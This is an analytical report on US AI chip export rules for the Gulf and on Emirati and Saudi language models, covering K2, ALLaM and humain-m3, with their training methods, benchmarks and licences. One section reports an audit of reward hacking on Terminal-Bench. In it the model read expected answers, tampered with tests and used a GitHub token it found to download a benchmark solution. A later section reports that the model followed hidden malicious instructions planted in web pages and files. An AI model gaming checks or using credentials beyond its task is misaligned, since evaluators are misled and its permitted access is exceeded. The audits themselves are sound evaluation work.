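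A US criminal case casts doubt on the claim that the size of AI servers alone makes smuggling them impractical. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two others with a scheme to divert AI servers to China. Prosecutors said the scheme had sent "massive quantities" there. The charges are allegations, and the case did not involve G42 or Humain. Sacks's argument about inspectors is better, because a few large data centres are much easier to check than hundreds of small buyers.

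Counting servers does not detect rental, because an inspector could find all 35,000 chips in the right building without learning who was using them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explained that Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad that they could not buy. In May 2025, Axios had found it unclear who would be allowed to use the Gulf chips, or for what. When the approvals came, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's House committee, said they had been granted "without guardrails or meaningful concessions", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi* (2025).

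Krishnamoorthi overstated his case, since the Commerce Department had announced conditions and the licences for the UAE did limit Chinese remote access. It was unclear whether the conditions were strict enough and whether BIS could enforce them. Not all the sceptics wanted a complete ban on Chinese customers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would have barred them from training advanced models or doing military and intelligence work, but saw an advantage for the United States in keeping Chinese companies dependent on foreign cloud services for other work.

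In March 2026, Sacks dismissed the diversion fears as "bogus" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). He argued that Iran would not be bombing the UAE's data centres if they were serving China. This is weak evidence, because Iran was attacking an American partner during a war, and its choice of targets is little guide to who rents the machines.

The administration's broader argument, as an earlier Just Security article put it, was that China would sell chips to the Gulf if the United States did not. Sacks asked, "Do we have to alienate everybody?" He had a point that treating a partner as a suspect could harm diplomatic relations, but it was doubtful that China could have replaced American chips in 2025. ChinaTalk objected that China was short of AI chips itself, so any it sent to the UAE or Saudi Arabia would have left fewer at home. Huawei could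 perhaps have supplied a showcase project, but hardly 500,000 advanced chips a year.

Selling American chips to the Gulf may keep Huawei out of the data centres without keeping out Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models. A Chinese developer gives up no scarce hardware when somebody in Riyadh downloads its weights, and a Saudi company can run them on Nvidia chips.

In November 2026 BIS accepted much of the critics' case about rental. The UAE had by then gained licence-free access to advanced chips, which removed the limits in individual licences. BIS replaced those limits with a general rule that took effect on 19 November, exactly a year after the approvals. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies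 whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, across a single data centre or several linked ones. The rule applies worldwide, and also when an operator takes on such customers after the chips have arrived.

The test is still who receives the computing power. If Humain downloads a Chinese model and trains it for its own use, it provides no computing power to the Chinese developer, so the rule does not appear to apply. If Humain trained a model on that developer's behalf, it would be providing the developer with computing power. In the same rule, BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule from its regulations, including 4E091, the classification for closed model weights. BIS can no longer revive that control by withdrawing its guidance and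 would have to write a new control.

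## MBZUAI's K2 models: from a Chinese base to a fully open one

The known terms of the Gulf chip licences do not restrict the use of Chinese base models, but MBZUAI stopped using one at about the time the licences were granted. In September 2025 it released K2 Think, which it built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In December, a month after BIS approved G42's chips, it released K2-V2, which it trained from scratch. If American pressure affected any developer's choice of base model, K2 is a likely example.

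The K2 line did not begin with Qwen, though. MBZUAI had already trained a 65-billion-parameter K2 from scratch and published it in 2024.

| Release | Date | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-65B | 2024 | 65 billion | Trained from scratch |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | Trained from scratch |
| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | 70 billion | K2-V2 |
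| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | Six models, 0.9 to 375 billion | Trained from scratch |

### Making K2 Think from Qwen2.5

K2 Think specialises in mathematical reasoning. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *K2-Think* that they chose Qwen2.5-32B because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, so they could test what their own training added. The model's size also allowed quick experiments.

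They began with supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate long step-by-step solutions from a public dataset of questions. Scores rose quickly in the first third of training and then mostly levelled off. By the end, the model solved about 79% of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems on a single attempt.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems whose answers a program can check, in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and the reading of tables. The team used GRPO, the DeepSeek method that TII later used for Falcon H1R. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the checker gives answer *i* a reward r_i, in the simplest case 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

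A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A_i is about 1.7 for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

This stage improved the AIME 2024 result by only about 5%. When the team applied the same reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5, the gain was nearly 40%, but that model was still much weaker than the one first trained on worked solutions.

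The last methods are used when somebody asks a question. A separate language model writes a short plan, K2 Think writes three answers using that plan, and another model compares the answers in pairs and picks one. This process generates a lot of text, so MBZUAI ran the system on Cerebras's very large chips. They produced about 2,000 tokens per second, ten times the speed of a typical cloud service, so an answer of 32,000 tokens took 16 seconds.

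### The dispute over K2 Think's scores

Cheng and colleagues claimed that K2 Think matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1, both much larger open-weight models. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon argued that its training data contained problems from the mathematics and coding tests used to evaluate it, that the team had compared its best of three answers with single answers from other models, and that the team had run some of those models on weaker settings.

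To illustrate the objection about three attempts, suppose a model solves a certain problem half the time. At least one of three attempts will be right 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), and a good judge will often pick out a right one. The published score therefore describes several models working together, but someone who downloads K2 Think's weights gets only one of them. The headline figure also averaged four mathematics tests, weighted by number of questions, so the largest test counted most.

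MBZUAI addressed the overlap in its next version. *K2 Think V2* (2026) lists the removal of test questions from the reinforcement learning data among its improvements, which suggests that the earlier data did overlap with the tests. MBZUAI also published results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

The K2 team checked K2 Horizon's training data for test questions more thoroughly. According to the model's technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team searched all the data for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in test questions, and had removed 88,625 documents by the time it compiled the figures. Such a search misses paraphrased or translated questions, so some overlap may remain.

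### K2-V2 and what "sovereign" means

K2-V2 gave the university a base model of its own again. It has 70 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. MBZUAI trained it first on general text, then on long documents and worked reasoning, and finally on example assistant answers. Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI releases K2 V2 open-source reasoning model* reports that it outperformed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and came close to the much larger Qwen3-235B. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 55.1% before the final training stage and 69.3% after it.

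For K2 Think V2, the team applied reinforcement learning to K2-V2 using much the same method as before. It ran about 200 training steps with answers of up to 32,000 tokens, then 50 more with answers of up to 64,000. It also filtered the problems by their difficulty for K2-V2, because GRPO gets no training signal from problems that the model always or never solves. Artificial Analysis found that when K2-V2 failed to answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 89% of the time, compared with 52% for K2 Think V2. The score for reasoning over long texts rose from 33% to 53%.

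MBZUAI called the result "100% sovereign" and said it had used only data that its own institute had curated. Sovereignty here means that the university chose the data and carried out every stage of the training, though the model still drew on the work of foreign ones. Some of the new science questions came from Nvidia's Nemotron dataset, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had written most of the answers in the fine-tuning data that MBZUAI released with K2-V2.

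### K2 Horizon and its largest model

MBZUAI launched K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026. The six models share most of their design and tools, and the university intends them for everything from watches to company servers. The largest is a mixture of experts. In most of its layers, a small component called a router looks at each token and selects 8 of 192 sub-networks, the experts. The layer adds up their outputs:

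y = Σ p_i(x) E_i(x)

Here x is the token, E_i(x) is the output of expert *i*, and p_i(x) is the weight the router gives that output. The sum covers only the eight selected experts, and one further expert processes every token. Only about a sixteenth of the model's parameters therefore work on any one token, which reduces computation. A server still has to store all the weights, because the router may select different experts for the next token, but when it handles a single request it reads only about 50 gigabytes of them per new token.

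The team trained this model on 15.1 trillion tokens of general material and another 1.9 trillion of more selective data, which also taught it to handle texts of up to 512,000 tokens. A last round of 330 billion tokens of examples brought the total to about 17.3 trillion. The earlier estimate of its training computation assumed 20 trillion tokens, so the estimate drops from 2.8 × 10²⁴ to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

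During the training run, the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, sometimes jumped without warning. On 40 occasions the engineers had to return to an earlier saved version and discard the work done since. At one point the software restarted from the same saved version more than 40 times before an engineer went further back. Few developers publish this kind of detail, which is useful to anyone planning a run of similar size.

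After general training, the team used reinforcement learning to make five specialist versions of the model, for search, office work, software tool use, science, and following instructions or declining to answer. It merged their weights into one model, then fine-tuned that model on demonstrations. The pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on command-line tasks, was 37.8% before these steps, 46.1% after the merge and 70.2% after fine-tuning.

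### Benchmark results and reward hacking

Artificial Analysis gave the largest K2 Horizon model 47 on its Intelligence Index, a combined score for agent work, coding, science and general ability. The model card from the university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, compares it on individual tests with two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and MiniMax-M3, as well as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 5.

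| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM 5.2 | MiniMax-M3 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon Verified (using software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 34.3 | 71.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 53.9 | 80.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 28.4 | 41.3 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 16.9 |

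K2 Horizon is strong at practical tasks but clearly behind in expert science. GLM 5.2 beats it on most tests but has twice as many parameters. The comparison leaves out Kimi K3, a Chinese model that the K2 team used as a teacher.

The university gave up some performance at 32 billion parameters by not starting from Qwen. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.8 27B scored 79.8% on Terminal-Bench, against 62.6% for the 32-billion-parameter K2 Horizon, and 90.5% on GPQA Diamond, against 82.8%. K2 Horizon does better at the smallest sizes. Its 7-billion-parameter model beat Qwen3.5 9B on nearly all the tests on which *K2-Horizon* compares them. On the software repair test SWE-bench Verified, for example, it scored 72.4% against 50.8%.

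The team also checked whether its largest model had earned its Terminal-Bench score honestly. Reward hacking means satisfying a test's automatic checker without doing the task as intended. The model had attempted each of 89 tasks eight times and passed 500 of the 712 attempts. Another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, read through the passes and flagged 24 of them as reward hacking. If these count as failures, the score drops from 70.2% to

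(500 − 24) / 712 = 66.9%

In eight of the flagged attempts, the model read the expected answer in files used to set up the task. In five it copied a fix from the public version of the software it was repairing, and in another five it used correct results that the task's files happened to contain. In four it downloaded the benchmark's official solution, and in two it tampered with the test.

In one task, the model had to recover data from an encrypted database log, but it opened the database, and doing so deleted the log. It then found a GitHub access token on the machine, located the task in the benchmark's public repository and wrote "Jackpot!" before downloading what it needed.

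The correction is small and doesn't change K2 Horizon's place in the table. But the rivals' scores in the same comparison weren't audited this way, so we can't tell whether they would fall by more or less.

### What MBZUAI published and when

On 3 September, K2 Horizon was an open-weight release with a promise of full openness. MBZUAI presented all six models as fully open at the launch, but IFM wrote on the largest model's card that it had released the final version and that intermediate checkpoints (versions saved during training), the data and the training code "will be released". The card for K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B has the same wording.

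MBZUAI had kept most of that promise by the time the technical report came out in November.

| Material | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Published | Published |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Promised | 380 published across the six models |
| General training data | Promised | 21.6 terabytes published, with some sources left out |
| Data for the later stages | Promised | Tools for regenerating it published |
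| Training code | Promised | Published, among 17 code repositories |
| Training logs | Not mentioned on the cards | Logs of 58 runs published |

The models and most of the data have an Apache 2.0 licence, but the web dataset has a Creative Commons licence that requires users to credit the source.

The K2 team does not redistribute the public datasets it used from Nvidia and others, although many are available from their original publishers. It also holds back its multilingual data, which includes the Arabic collection made for Jais. Outsiders could therefore repeat most of the English training but would have to collect the Arabic data themselves.

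Outsiders can study and imitate the later stages of training, but they can't reproduce them exactly. The published data tools, which anyone can run, use other AI models to write the training examples, and those models will not produce the same text twice.

Legal terms can also limit reuse. For K2 Think V2, the European Open Source AI Index's *K2* (2026) lists the code and models as Apache 2.0 but describes the dataset licences as "complicated". Still, MBZUAI has published far more than TII has for Falcon. Outsiders can use the logs and checkpoints to confirm that K2 Horizon's weights did not come from Qwen or any other existing model.

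### Safety tests

MBZUAI has published safety results for each recent K2 model. Middle East AI News reported that K2-V2 gave safe answers or suitable refusals about 86% of the time across 72 adversarial tests. It scored above 95% on chemistry, biology, financial compliance and social harms, but was still vulnerable to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training.

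K2 Think V2 scored between 97% and 98% on violent or criminal content, truthfulness, and bias. It scored 83% on privacy and physical safety, where MBZUAI rated the risk "critical". The model refused 89.5% of requests to write code that exploits security flaws.

The team ran K2 Horizon on a larger set of 88 chat tests, and K2-V2 on nearly all of them. Both models averaged 0.901 out of 1. K2-V2 resisted jailbreaks better, scoring 0.967 against K2 Horizon's 0.918, but K2 Horizon refused harmless requests less often, scoring 0.800 against 0.637.

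Four further sets of questions concern the UAE. One contains hostile requests about Emirati government bodies, members of the royal family, charities and infrastructure. K2 Horizon refused 99.5% of these, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each refused 96%. MBZUAI is a state-backed university and has an interest in which questions about the royal family count as harmful, so the high figure partly measures the model's agreement with the university's own definition. K2 Horizon refused only 12% of a separate set of controversial questions about the country.

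The results are much worse when K2 Horizon can use tools. The team gave it a browser, files and a command line, and tested it on 254 malicious tasks. It fully refused 46.9% of them, compared with 62.2% for GLM 5.2 and 57.5% for Kimi K3. In 40 of the tasks, the user's request was innocent but a web page or file contained hidden malicious instructions. K2 Horizon fully refused only one of these, and gave substantial help or took a harmful action in 25.

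The team concluded that its models recognise dangerous words better than dangerous actions. It advised keeping a person in charge of consequential steps and found no support for using a model of any size unattended. Yet two months earlier, MBZUAI had advertised the largest model as "enterprise-ready" and built for agentic work. Because the weights are open, MBZUAI can't make anyone follow the advice, and users can also train the models to stop refusing requests. The tests did not cover help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

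### The hardware and where it stands

The K2 team trained all six Horizon models on servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same theoretical speed, which puts it well above the threshold for a US export licence. *K2-Horizon* describes the processors, memory and network connections but not the servers' location or the total number of chips.

The other evidence doesn't show where the machines are. Middle East AI News describes the institute's centre in Sunnyvale, California, as the anchor of its launch, but the machines need not be near the researchers. The team copied its checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage, but it could have done that from anywhere. K2-V2 used servers of the same type and came out only a month after BIS approved G42's Blackwell chips, so its machines can't have been supplied under that approval.

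The university depended on American chips wherever the servers are. If they are in California, no export licence conditions applied to the training. If they are in Abu Dhabi, somebody must have obtained a licence, or had another authorisation after the rules changed in July 2026, and any conditions attached did not stop the university from publishing everything it trained.

### Why MBZUAI left Qwen

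The university gives sovereignty and openness as its reasons for building the whole model itself. Evidence for both predates the chip approvals. In September 2025, Cheng and colleagues described K2 Think as a way to learn best practices "for extending our in-house foundation models". They were already treating Qwen as a test bed. Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch also takes months, so MBZUAI must have decided on K2-V2 well before BIS approved G42's licence in November.

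Researchers had good reason to want a base other than Qwen2.5. Alibaba published the model's weights but not its training data, so MBZUAI could never offer a fully open model built on it. The missing data also made experiments harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data* reports on a study that traced much of Qwen2.5's progress in mathematics to test problems already in its training data. The same training methods failed on newly written problems. MBZUAI had chosen Qwen to find out how much its own work raised scores, but a team can't tell that if the base model has memorised the test.

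National prestige probably also played a part. MBZUAI coloured the models in its K2 Think V2 benchmark chart by country of origin, which would have been awkward for an Emirati model with a Chinese base.

The evidence for American pressure is circumstantial. Congressman Gallagher named MBZUAI in his 2024 letter about G42, and the trustees MBZUAI shares with G42 would have known that a Chinese base could attract attention in Washington. But no American official is known to have objected to K2 Think, and no known licence term would have required the change of base.

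K2 Horizon's training data and design further weaken the pressure explanation. Chinese models generated a large part of the data. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B produced 800 billion tokens of worked mathematics, and GPT-OSS rewrote some of Qwen3's solutions as study guides and dialogues, producing about 2 trillion more. A newer Qwen model generated 2.3 million examples of an agent working on code, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied material for the final stage. The K2 team also copied the layer dimensions of three Qwen3 models and based its expert layers on DeepSeek's design. The team disclosed all this two months after the launch.

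The team seems to have excluded material based on its licence, not its nationality. It removed text generated by China's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and by Meta's Llama, an American model, from public datasets of instructions and answers. Both models' licences have special terms for anyone who trains another model on their output. The team kept the output of Qwen3-32B, which has an Apache 2.0 licence.

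MBZUAI may still have thought that a Chinese base would look worse in Washington than Chinese training data, since a base model is named prominently, while training data is described in a technical report that few officials read. That concern would be more about appearances than about any rule. Saudi Arabia's Humain, which had received the same chip allowance as G42, evidently judged the risk differently, because it announced humain-m3, which has a Chinese base, on the day K2 Horizon came out.

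## ALLaM and Saudi Arabia's early ties to both American and Chinese AI

Before humain-m3, Humain had another Saudi model, ALLaM. The Saudi data authority, SDAIA, began developing ALLaM in 2023 and built its first versions on Meta's Llama 2, an American base model. Over the same years, a Saudi university made models with Chinese researchers, and the state oil company, Aramco, invested in Chinese AI. Most of this happened before BIS licensed chips for Humain in November 2025, so it shows how Saudi institutions behaved when they had less access to US chips to lose.

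### How SDAIA taught Llama 2 Arabic

*ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes four models. Three, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, started from Llama 2. SDAIA trained the fourth, also with 7 billion parameters, from scratch. The team began with Llama 2 because experimenting on an existing model is much cheaper, then used what it learned to train its own.

The first obstacle was Llama 2's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. It often split Arabic words into single letters or even bytes. The extra tokens slow down both training and answers, and they reduce how much text the model can read at once. If every Arabic word took five tokens, a model with a limit of 4,096 tokens would have room for only about 800 words.

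The team trained a second tokenizer on Arabic and added all its missing tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary. A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and Llama 2 had no embeddings for the new tokens. The team could have started with random numbers. Instead it split each new token into pieces with the old tokenizer and averaged the embeddings of those *k* pieces:

e_new = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_k) / k

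If Llama 2 had split a word into five single-letter tokens, the word's new token started with the average of those five tokens' embeddings. This average is a crude approximation of the word's meaning, but the model learned much faster from it than from random numbers.

The second obstacle was catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. The team guarded against this mainly by keeping English in the training text. After short trials of six mixtures, they chose 55% English and 45% Arabic. Half of the 540 billion Arabic tokens were machine translations of English text, partly because natural Arabic text was scarce. The translations also made training more stable and reduced the loss of English, perhaps because they helped the model connect the two languages.

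The team also kept the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, at the low level Meta had used at the end of its own training. When they raised it, the models usually lost much of their English. The team rejected dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training, because it helped Arabic but hurt English.

The team trained the smaller Llama-based models on 1.2 trillion tokens of this mixture and the 70-billion-parameter one on 600 billion. It trained the model it built from scratch on 4 trillion tokens of English, then on the same 1.2 trillion tokens of the mixture. In small trials, training on Arabic and English together from the start had sometimes slowed the learning of both.

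The formula used above for Falcon gives about 2.2 × 10²³ operations for the model trained from scratch, more than four times as many as for the Llama-based model of the same size, and about 6 × 10²³ for all four models together. Bari and colleagues put the project's total at 5 million hours on A100 chips, which at the speeds they report is enough for four or five times as much computation as the four models took. The remaining hours presumably went on experiments, fine-tuning and discarded runs.

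SDAIA used between 128 and 1,024 A100s at a time. SDAIA and Microsoft said in a joint statement that SDAIA trained ALLaM on Azure, Microsoft's cloud (Zawya, 2024). Like TII with Amazon, SDAIA could therefore rent American chips without importing them.

### What the extra training achieved

The Llama-based models improved greatly in Arabic and also gained in English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ArabicMMLU (a general knowledge test in Arabic), its English counterpart, and Saudi education exam questions.

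| Model | ArabicMMLU | English MMLU | Saudi exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 35.8 | 53.3 | 30.4 |
| ALLaM 13B | 68.1 | 61.8 | 65.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40.8 | 61.2 | 30.6 |
| ALLaM 70B | 75.9 | 75.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.3 | 78.4 | 71.4 |

These are the chat versions, so some of the gain comes from fine-tuning on instructions. On one test of English common sense, the smaller models, which have less capacity for a second language, got worse as they learned Arabic, while the largest improved in both languages.

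The exam results are the most convincing, because the training team had no access to the questions. The ArabicMMLU score for Llama 3 70B is implausibly low, since the 8-billion-parameter version scored 54.0. HUMAIN's later model card for *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview* lists Llama 3.3 70B at 72.0. ALLaM probably led Meta's newer models by a few points rather than forty.

The results on MT-Bench, a conversation test in which GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, have a similar problem. Bari and colleagues report that ALLaM 70B narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in Arabic, by 8.19 to 8.12. However, the model card for SDAIA's *ALLaM-1-13b-instruct* lists the same scores for each turn with Arabic and English swapped. If the card is right, GPT-3.5 Turbo was slightly ahead in Arabic, by 7.55 to 7.44.

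SDAIA also asked people to compare answers to 70 Arabic questions, each with a follow-up. They ranked ALLaM 13B behind only GPT-4 and level with Command R+, a much larger model from the Canadian company Cohere. That was a very good result for a 13-billion-parameter model in 2024.

### From IBM's platform to Humain Chat

SDAIA opened a pilot version of ALLaM to the public for a limited time in May 2023. A year later it released the 13-billion-parameter model on watsonx, IBM's AI platform for businesses. IBM (2024) described the model as "open-source (with optional AUP)", where AUP stands for acceptable use policy.

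The licence does not fit that description. SDAIA's *ALLaM 1 License* (2024) is royalty-free and allows users to modify and redistribute the model, but it requires them to follow Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 2. It also bars them from using ALLaM or its outputs to improve any other large language model, so under the licence a developer in Abu Dhabi could not have trained Jais on ALLaM's answers. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia's Allam LLM now available on Microsoft Azure* (2024) reported that only watsonx customers had access to the model.

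In September 2024 a second model with 7 billion parameters became available to Azure customers worldwide. Middle East AI News described it as based on Llama 2, but Microsoft's catalogue entry, SDAIA's *ALLaM-2-7b-instruct*, describes two-stage training from scratch. IBM and SDAIA also offered ALLaM on Deem, the Saudi government's cloud, which IBM says hosts 190 public bodies.

SDAIA first published weights that anyone could download in February 2025, when it put a 7-billion-parameter preview on Hugging Face. The preview's licence terms are less clear than those of the UAE's Apache 2.0 models. The model card refers users to a separate licence file. LM Market Cap's *HUMAIN's ALLaM* (2026), a guide from a model directory, calls the licence a "research license", which would normally exclude commercial use. A third party's converted copy of a related model, mradermacher's *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview-reasoning-GGUF*,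 is labelled Apache 2.0, but that label doesn't establish the terms of the original.

| Model | Date | Starting point | Access | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 70B | July 2024 (paper) | Llama 2 | No known public service | No |
| ALLaM-1 13B | May 2024 | Llama 2 | IBM watsonx | No |
| ALLaM-2 7B | September 2024 | From scratch | Microsoft Azure | No |
| ALLaM 7B preview | February 2025 | From scratch | Hugging Face | Yes |
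| ALLaM 34B | August 2025 | From scratch | Humain Chat | No |

The ALLaM preview averaged 64.4% across 12 Arabic tests, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Jais built on Llama 2 (58.3%) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B (60.6%). More than half of its lead over Qwen came from one set of multiple-choice questions on the Saudi school curriculum. In English, Qwen scored higher, 54.7% to 46.9%.

When Humain launched in May 2025, it took over ALLaM. SDAIA's model developers and the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI) also moved to Humain, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite*.

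On 25 August, three months before it received its chip licence, Humain launched ALLaM 34B in a free app, Humain Chat. More than 120 specialists worked on the model, and 600 subject experts helped refine it, according to HUMAIN (2025). The company hosts the app entirely on its own infrastructure in Saudi Arabia. It also said Cohere had verified ALLaM as the most advanced Arabic model built in the Arab world, a comparison that excludes American and Chinese models.

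Humain has not published the 34-billion-parameter model's weights, and LM Market Cap found no programming interface for it. Outside researchers had to test it through the app, as in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*. An app may add searches or hidden instructions, so the results of these tests reflect the app as well as the model.

### Chinese researchers, investments and models

Saudi Arabia's first notable AI collaboration with a Chinese institution produced AceGPT, which King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) developed with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, in 2023. The first models had 7 and 13 billion parameters and, like ALLaM, started from Llama 2.

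Chinese researchers helped build AceGPT, a Saudi model made almost entirely from American components. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) describes how the AceGPT team trained Llama 2 on Arabic text, then fine-tuned it on questions translated from English, with Arabic answers from GPT-4. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning with a reward model, a second model that scored answers partly on how well they suited Arab culture.

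For AceGPT 1.5, the team added Arabic tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary in stages and increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 360,000 to 3.6 million, according to *Arabic Stable LM* (2024). Version 2 included a 32-billion-parameter model, which averaged 62.2% on the Arabic tests in Humain's model card, just below the much smaller ALLaM preview. SDAIA tested ALLaM on ACVA, the AceGPT team's set of true-or-false questions about Arab culture.

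Aramco invested in Chinese AI through its venture capital fund Prosperity7, which in mid-2024 joined a $400 million funding round for Zhipu AI, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models. The round valued Zhipu at about $3 billion, and TechNode (2024) called Prosperity7 the first well-known foreign investor to back a Chinese rival to OpenAI. Prosperity7 was a minority investor, and the size of its share is not public.

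The Financial Times, as summarised by Asia Financial, quoted a person close to the fund as saying the Saudis did not want "Silicon Valley dominating this industry". That is an unusually plain statement of hedging, though it comes from one anonymous source. The deal came as American scrutiny of Middle Eastern funds was growing, according to Gulf News' *Aramco-owned Saudi fund joins $400 million financing for China AI firm Zhipu*.

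In January 2025 BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List, which does not force foreign shareholders to sell. Zhipu went public in Hong Kong a year later. It is unclear whether Prosperity7 still holds its Zhipu shares, but the fund continued to invest in Chinese AI. In 2025 it led a $73 million round for Spirit AI, which develops AI for robots, according to DealStreetAsia's *Aramco's Prosperity7 leads $73m financing in China's Spirit AI*.

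In early 2025, Aramco was also running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its Dammam data centre. It needed no deal with DeepSeek because the model's weights were public. Tareq Amin, who ran Aramco's digital subsidiary at the time, later became head of Humain. The known assurances he gave Washington in that role do not mention Chinese models.

That October, Aramco agreed in outline to put its AI assets into Humain, including a data centre with 19,000 chips from the American company Groq (Middle East AI News, in *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*). It is unclear whether Aramco's use of DeepSeek also moved to Humain.

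Chinese cloud companies had been in the kingdom longer. Alibaba's cloud business entered in 2022 through a joint venture with Saudi partners, including SCAI, which later became part of Humain. Huawei opened a group of data centres in Riyadh in September 2023 and planned to invest $400 million over five years. In 2025, Huawei was still working on the Saudi government's data platform. Even ALLaM had a Chinese supplier for a time. In February 2025, IBM and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo announced that they would offer it on Lenovo hardware, according to IBM (2025).

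Saudi Arabia's ties to China did not stop BIS from licensing as many chips for Humain as for G42, which had first given up its Huawei equipment and ByteDance shares. Aramco, KAUST and the government held most of the Saudi ties, so Humain could give assurances about its own purchases without the kingdom having to break with China. Washington may have asked for more in private, but the Saudi state kept its Chinese cloud suppliers.

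Saudi developers also had a technical reason to consider a Chinese model as the starting point for a large Arabic one. In SDAIA's own tests, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had the highest Arabic average of the open models on the preview's model card, at 76.9%, compared with 71.4% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

### How Saudi releases differ from Emirati ones

Developers in the UAE have usually published their largest models, including Falcon 180B, the 70-billion-parameter Jais and the largest K2 Horizon. SDAIA and Humain published a small ALLaM model but not the larger ones. They released the 34-billion-parameter model first to users of their own app, and other new versions first to customers of American cloud companies.

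The difference is even greater for training data. MBZUAI has published most of what it used for K2 Horizon. In 2024 the ALLaM team was still auditing its data and could not say whether it would ever share it. A year later Humain said it would never make the 34-billion-parameter model's training data public (Ismail, 2025, *Humain to launch ALLaM, 1st fully locally-built Arabic AI Model*).

Chip conditions do not explain this pattern well. SDAIA published the preview in February 2025, when the Diffusion Rule's caps on Saudi chip purchases were due to take effect within months. Humain may have withheld the 34-billion-parameter model out of caution, since it was waiting for its licence at the time, but American officials had little reason to object to an Arabic model that a Saudi team had trained from scratch.

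Humain had commercial reasons to keep the model closed, since it wanted people to use Humain Chat and anyone with the weights could have launched a competing app. Humain may also have wanted control over content. Ismail reports that the model has "cultural and political safeguards" for the region, which Humain could not enforce on downloaded copies.

The chip licence did not lead Humain to open ALLaM either. In September 2026, Middle East AI News still called the ALLaM family proprietary in an article about Humain's plan to publish the weights of humain-m3.

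## humain-m3: a Saudi model built on a Chinese one

Humain announced humain-m3 on 3 September 2026 at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh, less than ten months after BIS licensed its chips. Humain had commissioned the model from MiniMax, a Shanghai company listed in Hong Kong. A year earlier, MBZUAI had also built K2 Think on a Chinese model, but it only had to download Alibaba's weights. Humain hired a Chinese developer, so its case is a harder test of what the American chip licences allow.

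### The Chinese base model

MiniMax launched its M3 model on 1 June 2026 and published the weights. M3 is a mixture of experts with about 428 billion parameters, and it uses about 23 billion of them for each token. According to SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, 57 of the model's 60 layers have 128 experts each, and the router picks four of them for each token. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill about 856 gigabytes, so M3 needs a server full of AI chips, as the largest K2 Horizon does.

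MiniMax built the model to work with images and video as well as text, and to read up to a million tokens at once. Ordinary attention becomes very slow at that length, so M3 divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small component scores the blocks, and in most layers the model applies full attention only to the 16 with the highest scores:

16 × 128 = 2,048 tokens

That is about a five-hundredth of a million-token text. The overall reduction in computation is smaller, because the model still has to score every block and run its other computations. MiniMax says the model needs a twentieth of the computation per token that its previous generation, M2, needed for a text of that length.

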